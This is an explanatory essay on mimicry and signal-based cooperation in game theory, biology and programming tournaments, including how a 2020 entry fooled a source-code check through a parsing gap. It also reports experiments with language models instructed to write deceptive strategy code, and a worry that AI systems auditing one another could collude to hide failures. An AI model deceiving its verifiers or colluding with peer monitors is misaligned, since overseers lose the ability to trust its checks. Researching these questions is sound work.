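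In simulations with more frequent mutation, Wiseman and Yilankaya found that cooperation could last for long periods. It generally did better when mutual cooperation scored much higher than mutual defection, and when defecting against a cooperator added little. Yet in some cases a higher reward for defecting against a cooperator led to more cooperation, which they call surprising. One possible explanation is that a new signal can hardly spread while mimics are still scoring 5s against the last users of the old one. A higher reward helps the mimics take over faster, so the next signal may spread sooner.

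### What could stop the copying

A signal could be harder for mimics to show than for true members. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) models a group whose members show its mark without any sacrifice, while outsiders who want to pass as members may have to buy goods, learn skills or change their appearance. They may also suffer from abandoning their own identity.

If signaling takes *k* more points from a mimic than from a CliqueBot in the prisoner's dilemma, the mimic's lead shrinks to 2 − *m* − *k*. A difference of more than 2 points keeps mimics out, while at 1.5 points the population settles at half CliqueBots and half mimics. The 2, 0, 2 handshake had no such difference, because anyone who knew it could play it without losing more points than a loyal member.

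In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2019) let the ability to deceive evolve alongside preferences. Each individual in their model has preferences, which may differ from its real payoffs, and a level of cognitive sophistication. A higher level reduces the individual's payoff by more, but gives it some chance of deceiving a less sophisticated opponent. When the deception works, the deceiver sees the opponent's preferences and can make the opponent believe anything about its own next move. When it fails, or when the two are equally sophisticated, each sees the other's preferences and they play an equilibrium based on them. A visible preference for cooperation therefore works as a signal that a deceiver can fake.

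To find out when cooperation survives, Heller and Mohlin divide the cost of each higher level by its chance of deceiving an opponent at the lowest level. The smallest of these ratios is the effective cost of deception. In almost every game where a player can keep an opponent's payoff below the efficient one, the outcome with the highest total payoff is stable if and only if a player who deviates alone gains less than this cost.

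In the prisoner's dilemma used here, defecting against a cooperator gains 2 points. Suppose there is only one higher level, and programs at that level lose half a point per match. If they deceive opponents in a fifth of matches, they lose 2.5 points per deception, which is more than the 2 they gain, so cooperation is stable. If they deceive opponents in a third of matches, they lose only 1.5 points per deception, and cooperation is not stable.

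Heller and Mohlin also prove that in almost all games no inefficient outcome is stable. Part of their proof applies Robson's argument in a new way. If the most sophisticated individuals did badly against each other, a mutant could copy how they treat everyone else while playing efficiently with its own kind. So when deception is too easy for cooperation to be stable, universal defection is not stable either. This fits Wiseman and Yilankaya's cycle, although Heller and Mohlin only identify stable states and do not follow a population over time. Their result also depends on the assumption that equally sophisticated individuals cannot deceive each other, which means the most successful deceivers can still recognise their own kind.

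A large supply of unused signals helps in a different way, by giving mutants a message to recognise each other by. Heller and Mohlin note that other economists objected to Robson's argument on the grounds that it fails if the population already uses every available message. Even with a large supply, the argument can fail if residents respond to an unfamiliar message in a way that lowers the mutants' payoff. A large supply also delays mimics that have to find the current signal by chance, but not those that have seen it or been told what it is. In *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, cooperation did especially well when signals mutated at a moderate rate and strategies at a lower one. New signals could then appear without destroying useful ways of responding to them.

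### Green beards

The remaining possibility is to tie the signal to the cooperation itself, which biologists discuss as the green-beard effect. *Selfish genetic elements* recounts that Bill Hamilton devised it as a thought experiment and Richard Dawkins named it in *The Selfish Gene*. A green-beard gene, or a set of closely linked genes, must give its carriers a label, enable them to recognise that label, and make them help others who have it.

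A signal is vulnerable because it can be separated from the help it normally accompanies. *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* describes how a "falsebeard" gene can arise when mutation or recombination removes the help but leaves the signal. Selection then favours the gene's carriers. According to *Green beards in the light of indirect genetic effects*, biologists therefore usually assume that a single gene or very tightly linked genes must produce both the signal and the help, and they expect green beards to be rare.

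The soil amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* is a well-documented case. When food runs out, its cells gather into one structure. About 80% become spores, and the other 20% die forming a stalk that helps the spores disperse. One gene produces a signal on the cell's surface, and a neighbouring gene produces the receptor that detects a matching signal. Katoh-Kurasawa, Lehmann and Shaulsky disabled the receptor gene and left the signal in place (*The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum*, 2024).

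They then mixed these mutants with an equal number of normal cells. The mutants contributed little to the stalk, leaving most of that work to the normal cells. The mutants produced 1.4 million spores, more than seven times as many as when they developed alone, while the normal cells produced 24% fewer than they did alone. The mutants cheated only partners with the same version of the signal, and mutants without the signal could not cheat. The signal gets these mutants into the group just as 2, 0, 2 got David's program in, but the mutants take something from the members, which David's program did not.

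The mutants also harm themselves, because the receptor is essential for normal development. When they develop alone, fewer than 3% of their cells become spores, and even in the mixture they produced no more than half of all the spores. Katoh-Kurasawa and colleagues point out that sequenced wild strains do not carry these mutations, and suggest that selection removes the mutants whenever they develop by themselves. Normal cells accept the cheats, so their protection comes from the damage a cell suffers when it loses the receptor rather than from perfect recognition.

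The wild amoebae also have many versions of the signal, so a cheat with one version can't exploit every strain. Gruenheit, Parkinson and colleagues (2017), in *A polychromatic ‘greenbeard’ locus determines patterns of cooperation in a social amoeba*, compared natural variants of the two genes and found that the variants predicted which strains would cooperate.

In fission yeast, the signal and the help are linked even more tightly. *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast* describes a single gene whose surface protein makes cells stick together in clumps that protect them from acid. Sticking together is the label, the recognition and the help, so a mutation can hardly remove the help and leave the label. Cells without the gene sometimes get caught in the clumps and benefit at the others' expense, but they are not mimics, because they lack the label. When the two types started in equal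 numbers, carriers made up more than 80% of the clumps after 36 hours. When cells without the gene started as about 1% of a culture under acid stress, their share fell.

In the Darwin Game, a program's opening and its later moves are separate instructions, so its author can change one without changing the other.

### Recognition that evolved among programs

Recognition can also evolve without anyone designing it. In a 2017 study, Knight and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to train three programs. Each candidate started as half of a small population, with another program as the other half, and the algorithm favored candidates that took over most often. Two of the three trained programs developed handshakes. One opened with two cooperations and a defection, the other with a cooperation and two defections. The third, trained with random errors in 1% of moves, developed none.

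A program must defect at least once to distinguish its own kind from other friendly programs. Defecting on the first move is unwise because some opponents punish it for the rest of the match. The evolved openings avoid this risk and use few defections.

The handshakes were much better for defending a population than for invading one. When a single newcomer entered a population of fourteen, the two evolved handshake programs kept control in 99.7% and 99.5% of cases on average, compared with 95.9% for the trained program without a handshake and 92.9% expected by chance. As lone invaders of populations that size, the handshake programs gained nothing from a signal that no other program returned, and they ranked only 46th and 30th. The best invaders were generally cooperative programs without a strict handshake, which had learned to maximise their own points.

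These figures do not measure how well the handshakes would resist a mimic, because Knight and colleagues allowed no mutation during the population runs and none of the opponents had evolved to exploit the new signals. Even so, two existing programs, Fortress3 and Fortress4, happened to use an opening close enough to one of the evolved handshakes to cooperate with the program that used it.

The program that opened with two cooperations had some protection against crude mimics because it defected back if its partner defected later in the match. Wiseman and Yilankaya's CliqueBots respond only to the signal. A mimic that defected right after the handshake would gain 2 extra points once and then lose 2 points on every turn of mutual defection, but a mimic like David's would lose nothing.

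### Mutation and fixed programs

The Darwin Game had no mutation, so no new programs could appear after it began. The three mimics entered alongside the CliqueBots, rather than arising after the CliqueBots had succeeded, and helped stop them from taking over. Once the CliqueBots had disappeared, no coalition with a new signal could appear. With mutation, a mimic that skipped the useless handshake could also have appeared and spread.

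The tournament therefore can't show how long a signal would last or how often cooperation would return. The models also don't show how soon a person who knows the signal will exploit it, since their mutants do not plan. Fixed programs could produce something like the cycle only if the same people entered several tournaments and revised their programs in between. Axelrod's second tournament came slightly closer to this, because its entrants knew the results of the first.

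## Comparing source code, and how a mimic passed the comparison

If programs can read each other's source code, a group can check the instructions behind an opponent's moves, including its moves against outsiders, instead of relying on a handshake. The earliest work on this idea concerned a single-turn prisoner's dilemma, in which nobody can punish a defection later.

### Cooperation between identical programs

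McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates if its opponent's source code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each earns 3. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects and the player who switched earns at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Moshe Tennenholtz, who rediscovered the program in 2004, called a pair of programs with this property a program equilibrium. Without access to the code, the only equilibrium of the single-turn game is mutual defection.

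*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot. Like the CliqueBots of 2001, it cooperates only with its own group, but its test is much stricter. David's program could not have passed that test, because the instruction to cooperate with outsiders would have made its text different. Programs with the same text also follow the same rules in matches the other members never see.

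The test also rejects harmless programs. Two cooperators defect against each other if their code differs by even one variable name or extra space. Howard wrote his program in BASIC and McAfee wrote his in the notation of mathematical logic, so the two programs would defect even though they follow the same rule. LaVictoire and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to know about all of them in advance.

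### Cooperation by proof

LaVictoire and colleagues wanted a program that could work out for itself which opponents to cooperate with. Their FairBot reads the opponent's code and searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proof must follow from the standard axioms of arithmetic, which are enough because logicians can translate statements about programs into statements about numbers. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no opponent can exploit it.

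The outcome is less obvious when FairBot meets a copy of itself. Each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the question. If the axioms prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for a statement S, they also prove S. In this case, S is the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.

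1. If S is provable, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so S is true. This follows from FairBot's code, so the axioms prove it.
2. By Löb's theorem, the axioms therefore prove S.
3. FairBot finds this proof and cooperates.

The argument still works if two people write their FairBots differently. Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does, so if "both cooperate" is provable, both do cooperate. By Löb's theorem, it again follows that "both cooperate" is provable. The programs can be in different languages and even use somewhat different axioms.

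FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, which LaVictoire and colleagues consider a waste of points. Their PrudentBot adds a requirement to check how the opponent treats a third program: there must be a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. A coalition like David's could in principle do the same by requiring proof that a member plays 3 against outsiders, a test his program would have failed.

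This second proof needs stronger axioms. To show that FairBot defects against a constant defector, PrudentBot must show that FairBot's search for a proof of cooperation will fail. Proving this from the axioms of arithmetic alone would also prove those axioms consistent, which Gödel showed is impossible if they are consistent. PrudentBot therefore adds the assumption that the axioms are consistent.

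A real program also has to stop searching for a proof eventually. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, studied programs that search only proofs up to a fixed length. If the limit is high enough, a program that defects unless it can prove its opponent will cooperate still cooperates with a copy of itself. The search would take far too long to run, so Duclaux and colleagues proved what the programs would do and had a computer check the proofs.

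They showed that this suspicious program exploits a trusting one, which cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent will defect. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in one program gives the other, and the same exchange turns any proof into another of equal length, so the two programs must make opposite choices. Since the suspicious program never cooperates with a defector, it defects and the trusting one cooperates. A group that admits everyone it cannot prove to be a cheat risks being exploited in the same way.

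Suspicion also has a disadvantage. Some opponents might defect if they can prove they are facing one particular program, and cooperate with every other program. To be sure that such an opponent will cooperate, the suspicious program has to prove that the opponent's search for a proof will fail. Nobody knows whether the suspicious program's proof fits within the same length limit. If it doesn't, the suspicious program defects against an opponent that was going to cooperate.

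Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of eight kinds of program, including the suspicious and trusting ones. Programs that scored higher became more common. When the programs could read each other's code, every population ended in full cooperation. In most of them, the suspicious program survived alongside unconditional cooperators, which score just as high once the defectors have gone. A population of only unconditional cooperators would be open to invasion.

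### Simulating the opponent

A program can also run its opponent's code to find out what it does. But if two programs simulate each other, each simulation starts another and neither program finishes. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a solution that Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent and copies its choice.

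When two such programs meet, each new simulation has a chance ε of being the last. The last one cooperates, and each earlier run copies the choice of the run it started, so both programs always cooperate. If ε is 5%, each decision takes 20 runs on average. Participants in one source-code contest called this program MimicBot too, although it copies an opponent's choice rather than a group's signal.

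A constant defector earns 5 points from this program with probability ε and 1 point otherwise, an average of 1 + 4ε. When ε is 5%, this is 1.2 points, compared with 3 for cooperating. If ε is at most a third, an opponent cannot do better by mixing cooperation and defection.

The program has a small chance of cooperating unconditionally, even with a constant defector, so it would fail PrudentBot's second requirement. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) therefore gives a version of PrudentBot that requires only a proof that the opponent defects with high probability. A bigger problem arises with three players, because each simulation then starts two more with probability 1 − ε. That is 2 − 2ε new simulations on average, so the expected number grows exponentially if ε is small.

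In practice, it is hard to predict what a stranger's code will do. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* reports that in a 2013 tournament with visible source code, the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played randomly. Running an opponent's code can also be dangerous, as the 2020 tournament showed.

### The CloneBot pact

lsusr (2020), in *The Darwin Game*, announced a new version of Mowshowitz's tournament on the online forum LessWrong. Programs could now read their opponent's source code, and they knew which round they were in. Two copies of the same program automatically received the maximum, 2.5 points a turn each, without having to negotiate. Entrants were free to form alliances, and lsusr added some simple programs of his own to make the early rounds more interesting.

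A participant called Vanilla_cabs thought the 2001 coalition had failed because it could not make its members keep their promise. Vanilla_cabs proposed that members submit CloneBot, a program that checked whether its opponent contained the same code. CloneBots would cooperate with each other and become more aggressive towards outsiders as the tournament went on.

If all members had submitted the same program, none could have beaten the others, so each could add private code, called the payload, which would take over from round 90. By then the group hoped to have eliminated everyone else. The check confirmed that the shared code was identical but did not cover what the payload would do.

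Two CloneBots also used their payloads to decide which would start with the larger share, 3. They compared the payloads' lengths and took the round number into account, so the advantage changed sides every round. They lost no points to a handshake or to random negotiation.

The pact needed at least six members and attracted ten, including Vanilla_cabs. Measure, who did not join, objected that everyone would prefer the alliance not to exist, but that once it did, each person would rather be in it. Measure also asked potential members how surprised they would be if somebody got around the check.

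Several members did try. Vanilla_cabs had deliberately left an obvious flaw in the early code to see who would report it. Of the three people who saw that version, only Lanrian did. In *Explanation of my strategy and thought process in chronological order*, Taleuntum admitted joining insincerely and planning to use the flaw. After Vanilla_cabs fixed it, Taleuntum found no other flaw to exploit and stayed loyal.

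The third, philh, had also planned to betray the group. After the fix, philh asked for a change to the rules of the check, hoping to create a new loophole. Vanilla_cabs granted an exception, but philh could not find a use for it. When lsusr then mistakenly said that a line using this exception would get a program disqualified, philh kept quiet, hoping another member would include such a line. One did, but lsusr corrected the mistake and let the program play.

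Vanilla_cabs suspected that philh was hiding something, but kept the would-be cheats because the group seemed close to its minimum size. Vanilla_cabs did not fully trust Lanrian either, because Lanrian had asked for the code to be easier to simulate. Lanrian had made the request honestly, so that other programs could predict what CloneBots would do and cooperate with them more efficiently.

### How EarlyBirdMimicBot passed the check

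Multicore, the member who succeeded, considered the CloneBots a serious threat and joined intending to get around their check. When Vanilla_cabs asked for comments on the code, Multicore offered some but deliberately said nothing about security. After the final version came out, Multicore took more than eight hours to find a weakness.

The check and the Python interpreter, which runs the programs, used different rules for where a line of text ends. The interpreter skips comments, which are notes for human readers that run to the end of a line. Multicore's program, EarlyBirdMimicBot, contained the shared code that the check required, divided into the required lines. But the interpreter treated part of that code as belonging to one long comment, so it skipped that part and ran Multicore's own instructions instead.

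EarlyBirdMimicBot cooperated with the CloneBots until round 90, as the pact required. But it also cooperated with outsiders after the CloneBots had begun to attack them, as David's program had in 2001. The check compared text to verify a promise about behaviour. Identical text guarantees identical behaviour only if the check parses the text the same way as the interpreter that runs it.

Duclaux and colleagues prove a general result about this kind of gap. Suppose each player can replace their program with one that makes any move they like, without changing anything the opponent observes. Then the equilibria in which players do not randomise have the same outcomes as they would if players could not read each other's code. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players defect. In 2020 only one member found such a replacement, so the other CloneBots still cooperated with each other.

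After Multicore explained the trick, members discussed how they could have prevented it. One suggested requiring the whole payload to fit on a single line, but Vanilla_cabs feared that some members would then submit programs that did not work. Another suggestion was to stop using the function that split the text into lines. philh replied that they would still have needed something similar to check the payload, and that a replacement could easily have had the opposite flaw. Comparing the instructions that the interpreter extracts from each program would have been a more direct solution. It would have exposed the missing code, though not necessarily other weaknesses.

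### The official result and its causes

According to the conclusion of *The Darwin Game* (2020), MeasureBot, written by Measure, led the official run until round 20. EarlyBirdMimicBot then took the lead and kept it, and by round 1,208 it was the only program left. Insub's simple cooperative program came second, and Mowshowitz, who had entered again, came third. The CloneBots died out before round 90, so their payloads never took over.

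Earlier runs had gone differently, but they were faulty. In one, the software gave each program its own previous move instead of its opponent's. Taleuntum's loyal CloneBot won that run, and the mimic died out. Another run, which *The Darwin Game* (2020) labels unofficial, accidentally left out one entry. MeasureBot and the mimic also led early in that run, and *The Darwin Game Rounds 10 to 20* shows MeasureBot still ahead at round 20.

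We can't tell from the official result how much of the win came from mimicry, because Multicore had several other advantages. Two people without time to write a serious entry had agreed to submit a program called PasswordBot to help Multicore. PasswordBot played 3 on the first two turns. If the opponent played 2 both times, PasswordBot played 2 for the rest of the match. Otherwise it kept playing 3. In a match of 100 turns, an opponent programmed with the password could score 4 points on the first two turns and 294 on the others, for a total of 298, compared with 250 for ordinary cooperation.

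EarlyBirdMimicBot found the password by simulation. To guard against hostile code, Multicore had limited simulation to programs with at most two opening brackets, since anything dangerous would probably need more. This rule was so cautious that the bot ended up simulating only the PasswordBots.

An entry called AbstractSpyTreeBot simulated its opponents without enough protection. When it ran MeasureBot's code, that code changed AbstractSpyTreeBot so that it played 0 for the rest of the match, which let MeasureBot take all 5 points on every turn. This probably contributed less to MeasureBot's early lead than its play against lsusr's simple programs did, because AbstractSpyTreeBot made up only about 2% of its opponents at first.

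EarlyBirdMimicBot also played well in the early rounds without deception. If an opponent outside the pact played 3 ten times in a row, the mimic gave in and accepted 2 points a turn. Later it refused to let attackers outscore it. During the unofficial run, even a program that always played 2 did very well in the early rounds, and Multicore thought that giving in to attackers explained a good part of the mimic's lead.

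The automatic cooperation between copies then helped whichever program was ahead. Suppose two programs hold 60% and 40% of the pool, and each loses 1.5 points in a match against the other while they settle who starts with the 3. The larger one loses these points less often because it meets more of its own copies, so it averages 249.4 points a match and the smaller one 249.1. The difference is only about 0.1% a round, but the tournament lasted more than a thousand rounds.

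At first, passing the check probably saved the mimic only the few points that strangers lose while coordinating, because the CloneBots were still fairly cooperative with outsiders. It became more valuable as the CloneBots grew hostile. In the unofficial run, Multicore noticed that the mimic's share started rising again around round 10, and thought this was mainly because the CloneBots were attacking others more. Their own share was also falling because, as in 2001, there were too few of them to benefit from attacking.

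A small simulation that Taleuntum ran before the tournament suggests that mimicry alone was not enough to win outright. It included eight programs, among them EarlyBirdMimicBot, both PasswordBots and three CloneBots. The mimic finished with about the same share of the pool as two of the CloneBots. But this was a single run with few outsiders for the mimic to cooperate with. After the official run, Multicore thought the best program to add to the pool would probably be another mimic, one that played the early rounds like MeasureBot. Multicore also wondered who would have won without EarlyBirdMimicBot. A rerun in which EarlyBirdMimicBot failed the check but otherwise played the same way would have measured the value of mimicry more directly.

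### Language models that write and read programs

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of an opponent's code, so that a program can respond to what the code does without the matching text or formal proof that earlier programs relied on.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models understand such code. They collected 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten turns with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model they tested, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when they removed comments and the names of the strategies, and 84% of the time when they also replaced nearly all the other names with meaningless strings. Programs that made random choices were harder to judge. The models date from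 2025, so current ones would probably do better. But the test covers only how a program behaves towards an opponent that always cooperates, so a mimic like David's, which cooperated with everyone, would count as cooperative.

In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had the model Kimi-K2 write programs that played each other. The agents played ten games, and after each one they saw their opponent's last program and wrote a new one of their own. Some agents were told to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where this helped, for instance by making their code misleading.

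The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly wrote code that seemed mainly intended to mislead. Another model judged this from the code and the agent's description of its strategy, which the opponent did not see. Even so, the deceptive agents did not score much more than their opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time, often variants of tit-for-tat, and relied less on reading the opponent's code during play.

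Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to calculate which type of agent would spread in a population. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of only cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of only deceptive ones. They also tested a game in which two players collect coins on a grid, and a player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of their colour. In that game, the agents that simply maximised their score always took over. So being able to read code did not reliably favour cooperators.

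In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, players write their strategies in ordinary prose instead of code, and a language model applies them to decide who shares and who takes everything. Among nine strategies, the winner shared with exactly those players who would share with it. The strategy that always took everything came last, and the one that always shared came second to last. The rules banned secret handshakes because the codeword a strategy reacts to has no effect on how its opponent behaves.

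Multicore's trick would not work in this game, because the same model reads a strategy and carries it out. A player could still gain if the model misread a strategy. Three models judged all 81 pairings, and each pair of models agreed on at least 93% of them. Most disagreements were about how a strategy treats third parties, such as whether it is generous to players who exploit others.

Programs that can recognise each other's intentions can also cooperate at everyone else's expense. Duclaux and colleagues worry that AI systems assigned to check one another might hide each other's failures. In their simulations, giving programs more information about their opponents generally increased cooperation, so the researchers suggest that designers should control how much such systems can learn about each other.

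## Exploiting a partner while seeming to cooperate

David's program and EarlyBirdMimicBot cooperated with their fellow members and broke the agreement only in matches against outsiders. A mimic can also cheat the partner it is playing, even though that partner sees every move. It can wait until the partner has too little time left to respond, or take so little at a time that the partner keeps cooperating.

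Waiting to exploit a partner works only for a player who knows roughly when the cooperation will end. The entrants of 2001 didn't know this, but the members of the CloneBot pact knew their cooperation would end at round 90.

### Why a selfish player waits

In matches of known length, people often cooperate until near the end, even though reasoning backward from the last turn leads to constant defection. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that rational, selfish players can do this too if one of them thinks there is a slight chance that the other can play only tit-for-tat. In their model, the other player is in fact selfish and knows about this doubt.

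If the selfish partner defects when tit-for-tat would have cooperated, it reveals that it is selfish. The backward reasoning then applies, and both players defect on every remaining turn. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the selfish partner gains 2 extra points once, then earns 1 point a turn when it could have had 3. It therefore imitates tit-for-tat while many turns remain. It must also answer every defection with a defection, because forgiving one would reveal it too. The other player then has good reason to cooperate with either kind of partner.

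Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of turns with a defection has a limit that does not depend on the length of the match. Suppose the payoffs are the usual ones and the other player thinks there is a probability δ that the partner plays tit-for-tat. By their argument, a selfish partner then imitates tit-for-tat as long as more than 6/δ + 2 turns remain. If δ is 10%, that is 62 turns, so in a match of 1,000 turns the imitation lasts for at least the first 938. The true figure is probably higher, because the limit is loose. For one set of payoffs, it allows defections in the last ten turns even when the partner is certain to play tit-for-tat, although only the last turn should then have one.

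Imitating tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation even when it fools nobody. Suppose the first player knows that the partner is selfish, but the partner isn't sure that the first player knows. The partner keeps imitating tit-for-tat in the hope of being believed, and the first player pretends to believe it, because both earn more that way. The same holds if the doubt is about whether the partner knows that the first player knows, and so on. Cooperation fails from the start only if the partner's selfishness is common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

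Cooperation also depends on what the players suspect about each other. If the suspicion is only that the other player might enjoy mutual cooperation, both players must have it for cooperation to be possible, and even then cooperation is not guaranteed.

### A match of three turns

The calculation is easier if one player moves first on each turn and the other replies after seeing the move. Cox, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, solved this version for an experiment. Mutual cooperation earns each player 7 points and mutual defection 4. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 12, and the cooperator gets 0.

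In a three-turn match, the first mover might think there is a 40% chance that the second mover plays tit-for-tat, which here means copying the first mover's latest move, and a 60% chance that the second mover is selfish.

On turn 3, a selfish second mover defects because it is the last turn. Cooperating therefore earns the first mover 7 points if the partner plays tit-for-tat and 0 otherwise, while defecting earns 4. To justify cooperating, the first mover must be at least 4/7, or about 57%, sure that the partner plays tit-for-tat.

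Turn 2 is harder. If a selfish second mover always cooperated there, the first mover would learn nothing, would still be only 40% sure, and would defect on turn 3. The second mover would have given up 5 points for nothing. But if a selfish second mover always defected on turn 2, cooperation there would prove that the partner played tit-for-tat. The first mover would then cooperate on turn 3, and a selfish player could exploit this by cooperating on turn 2 after all. In equilibrium, the selfish player has to randomise:

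| Turn | First mover's belief that the partner plays tit-for-tat | First mover cooperates | Selfish partner returns cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Always | Always |
| 2 | 40% | Always | Half the time |
| 3, after cooperation on turn 2 | 57% | Five times in eight | Never |
| 3, after a defection on turn 2 | 0% | Never | Never |

The 57% comes from Bayes' rule, 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), and leaves the first mover indifferent on turn 3. The five in eight leaves the selfish player indifferent on turn 2, because both choices then bring an average of 16 points over the last two turns. On turn 1 the selfish player does better by cooperating, which brings 7 + 16 = 23 points, than by defecting, which brings 12 + 4 + 4 = 20.

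A first mover who meets a selfish partner averages 13.25 points in this match, compared with 12 if both had defected throughout. The selfish partner averages 23. So the cheated player still does better than if the partner's selfishness had been obvious from the start, unlike a player who meets a mimic that attacks right after the handshake.

In longer matches, a much smaller doubt is enough. Each extra turn multiplies the initial belief the first mover needs by 4/7, so a ten-turn match requires less than 0.4%. If the first mover's belief is 10%, a selfish partner cooperates with certainty for the first five of the ten turns and randomises after that.

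### When partners could see the record

Andreoni and Miller tested the theory in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and concluded that it predicted behaviour well. Cooperation was more common in early turns than in late ones, as the theory implies, but other explanations imply this too. Cox and colleagues note that in a similar experiment by Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross, only 25% of individual players behaved as the theory predicts.

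Their own experiment removed the doubt that the theory depends on. At Ohio State University, 264 people played two sets of five ten-turn matches, nearly always against a new partner in each match. They used the payoffs above and stayed first or second movers throughout. Before the second set, the experimenters showed one group both players' complete records from the first set. In the other group, only second movers saw their partner's record. The players did not know during the first set that their records would be shown, so they could not have shaped their records with that in mind.

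A record that includes an unprovoked defection shows that a player does not follow tit-for-tat, and both players knew that the other had seen it. According to the theory, cooperation with such a partner should collapse. Instead, it rose:

| Second mover's record | First movers cooperating, set 1 | Set 2 | Second movers returning cooperation, set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 43.2% | 53.4% | 56.4% | 67.5% |
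| Shown | 42.9% | 60.9% | 57.0% | 73.1% |

The difference between the groups in the second set could be due to chance (two-sided p-values of 0.13 and 0.14), so it is weak evidence that showing the record helps. The results are better evidence against the predicted collapse, and the behaviour of individuals is also evidence against it. In the group with open records, 38 second movers had mostly defected from the start or mostly cooperated for a while and then defected for good. Only 10 of them usually defected from the start in the second set, and 21 became more cooperative than the theory allows. None of the 12 who had cooperated first and defected later switched to defecting from the start.

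First movers paid attention to the records. Those who usually opened with cooperation lasted an average of 3.2 turns before defecting against a partner known to have defected early, compared with 6.4 turns against such partners when the record was hidden. Against partners known to have defected late, they lasted 7.6 turns instead of 8.2. More suspicious first movers, who had usually opened with a defection, lasted 4.0 turns against these late defectors instead of 2.2. First movers seem to have used the record to predict how long cooperation would last, rather than taking it as proof that cooperation was impossible.

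Cox and colleagues built a simpler model on this idea. Each player guesses when the other will stop cooperating and chooses the best time to stop, without considering what the other expects. If both players think every stopping point is equally likely, the first mover plans to cooperate for nine turns and the second mover for eight. Even if they think early stops are likelier, they may still plan to cooperate for eight and six turns, respectively. Learning that a partner has previously cooperated for eight turns before defecting is therefore good news for a player who expected fewer.

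Other experiments have produced mixed evidence on whether people imitate cooperators deliberately. Kagel and McGee, whose work Cox and colleagues describe, let two-person teams discuss their moves in a chat. The teams tried to defect one turn before their opponents, but their chats contained no sign that they were trying to pass as irrational cooperators. Reuben and Suetens let players choose one action for the last turn and another for earlier turns. Between a third and two thirds of the second movers who cooperated did so for the sake of their reputation. So some people delay defection strategically, but a late defection alone does not prove that a player was pretending to be tit-for-tat.

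In a population where every program cooperates until the last turn, one that defects on that turn gains 2 points. Once such programs are common, one that defects a turn earlier does better. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, found that simulated populations eventually lost all cooperation in this way, though partial cooperation could flourish for a long time first.

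### Small thefts in Axelrod's tournaments

Several entries in Axelrod's tournaments instead slipped single defections into cooperative play. JOSS, from the first tournament, played tit-for-tat but defected at random on a tenth of the turns when tit-for-tat would have cooperated. TESTER, from the second, defected on the first turn to test the opponent's response. If the opponent ever defected, TESTER cooperated once to make up for its own defection and then played tit-for-tat. Otherwise it cooperated twice and then defected on every other turn.

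TRANQUILIZER was more careful. It usually cooperated for the first one or two dozen turns before trying a defection. If the opponent went on cooperating, it defected more often, but never twice in a row and never on more than a quarter of its turns. Against an opponent that always cooperates, defecting on a quarter of the turns earns 3.5 points a turn and leaves the opponent 2.25. That is still much more than the 1 point the opponent would get from mutual defection, so tolerating the defections might be reasonable.

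These methods worked against forgiving programs. Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. In the second, TESTER exploited it without triggering retaliation. Once TESTER began alternating between defection and cooperation, it earned 4 points a turn while tit-for-two-tats earned 1.5. Tit-for-two-tats came 24th overall, but TRANQUILIZER came 27th and TESTER 46th, because they lost more from retaliation than they gained from forgiving programs.

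In a 200-turn match against tit-for-tat, JOSS first defected without provocation on turn 6. Tit-for-tat copied the defection, JOSS copied it back, and the two took turns defecting. After JOSS defected without provocation again on turn 25, both defected for the rest of the match. JOSS won by 241 points to 236, but each would have earned 600 if both had cooperated throughout.

Tit-for-tat can never trail its opponent by more than 5 points. It falls 5 points behind if the opponent defects while tit-for-tat cooperates, but it then defects until the opponent cooperates, and on that turn it regains the 5 points.

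### Draining tit-for-tat in the Darwin Game

Copying the opponent gives no such protection in the Darwin Game. After the first turn, two CloneBots cooperated by each repeating the number its partner had just played. Multicore realised that a mimic which had passed their check could exploit this by playing 0, 5, 1, 4, 2, 3 over and over. If the CloneBot starts with 3, the first six turns look like this:

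| Turn | Mimic plays | CloneBot plays | Mimic scores | CloneBot scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
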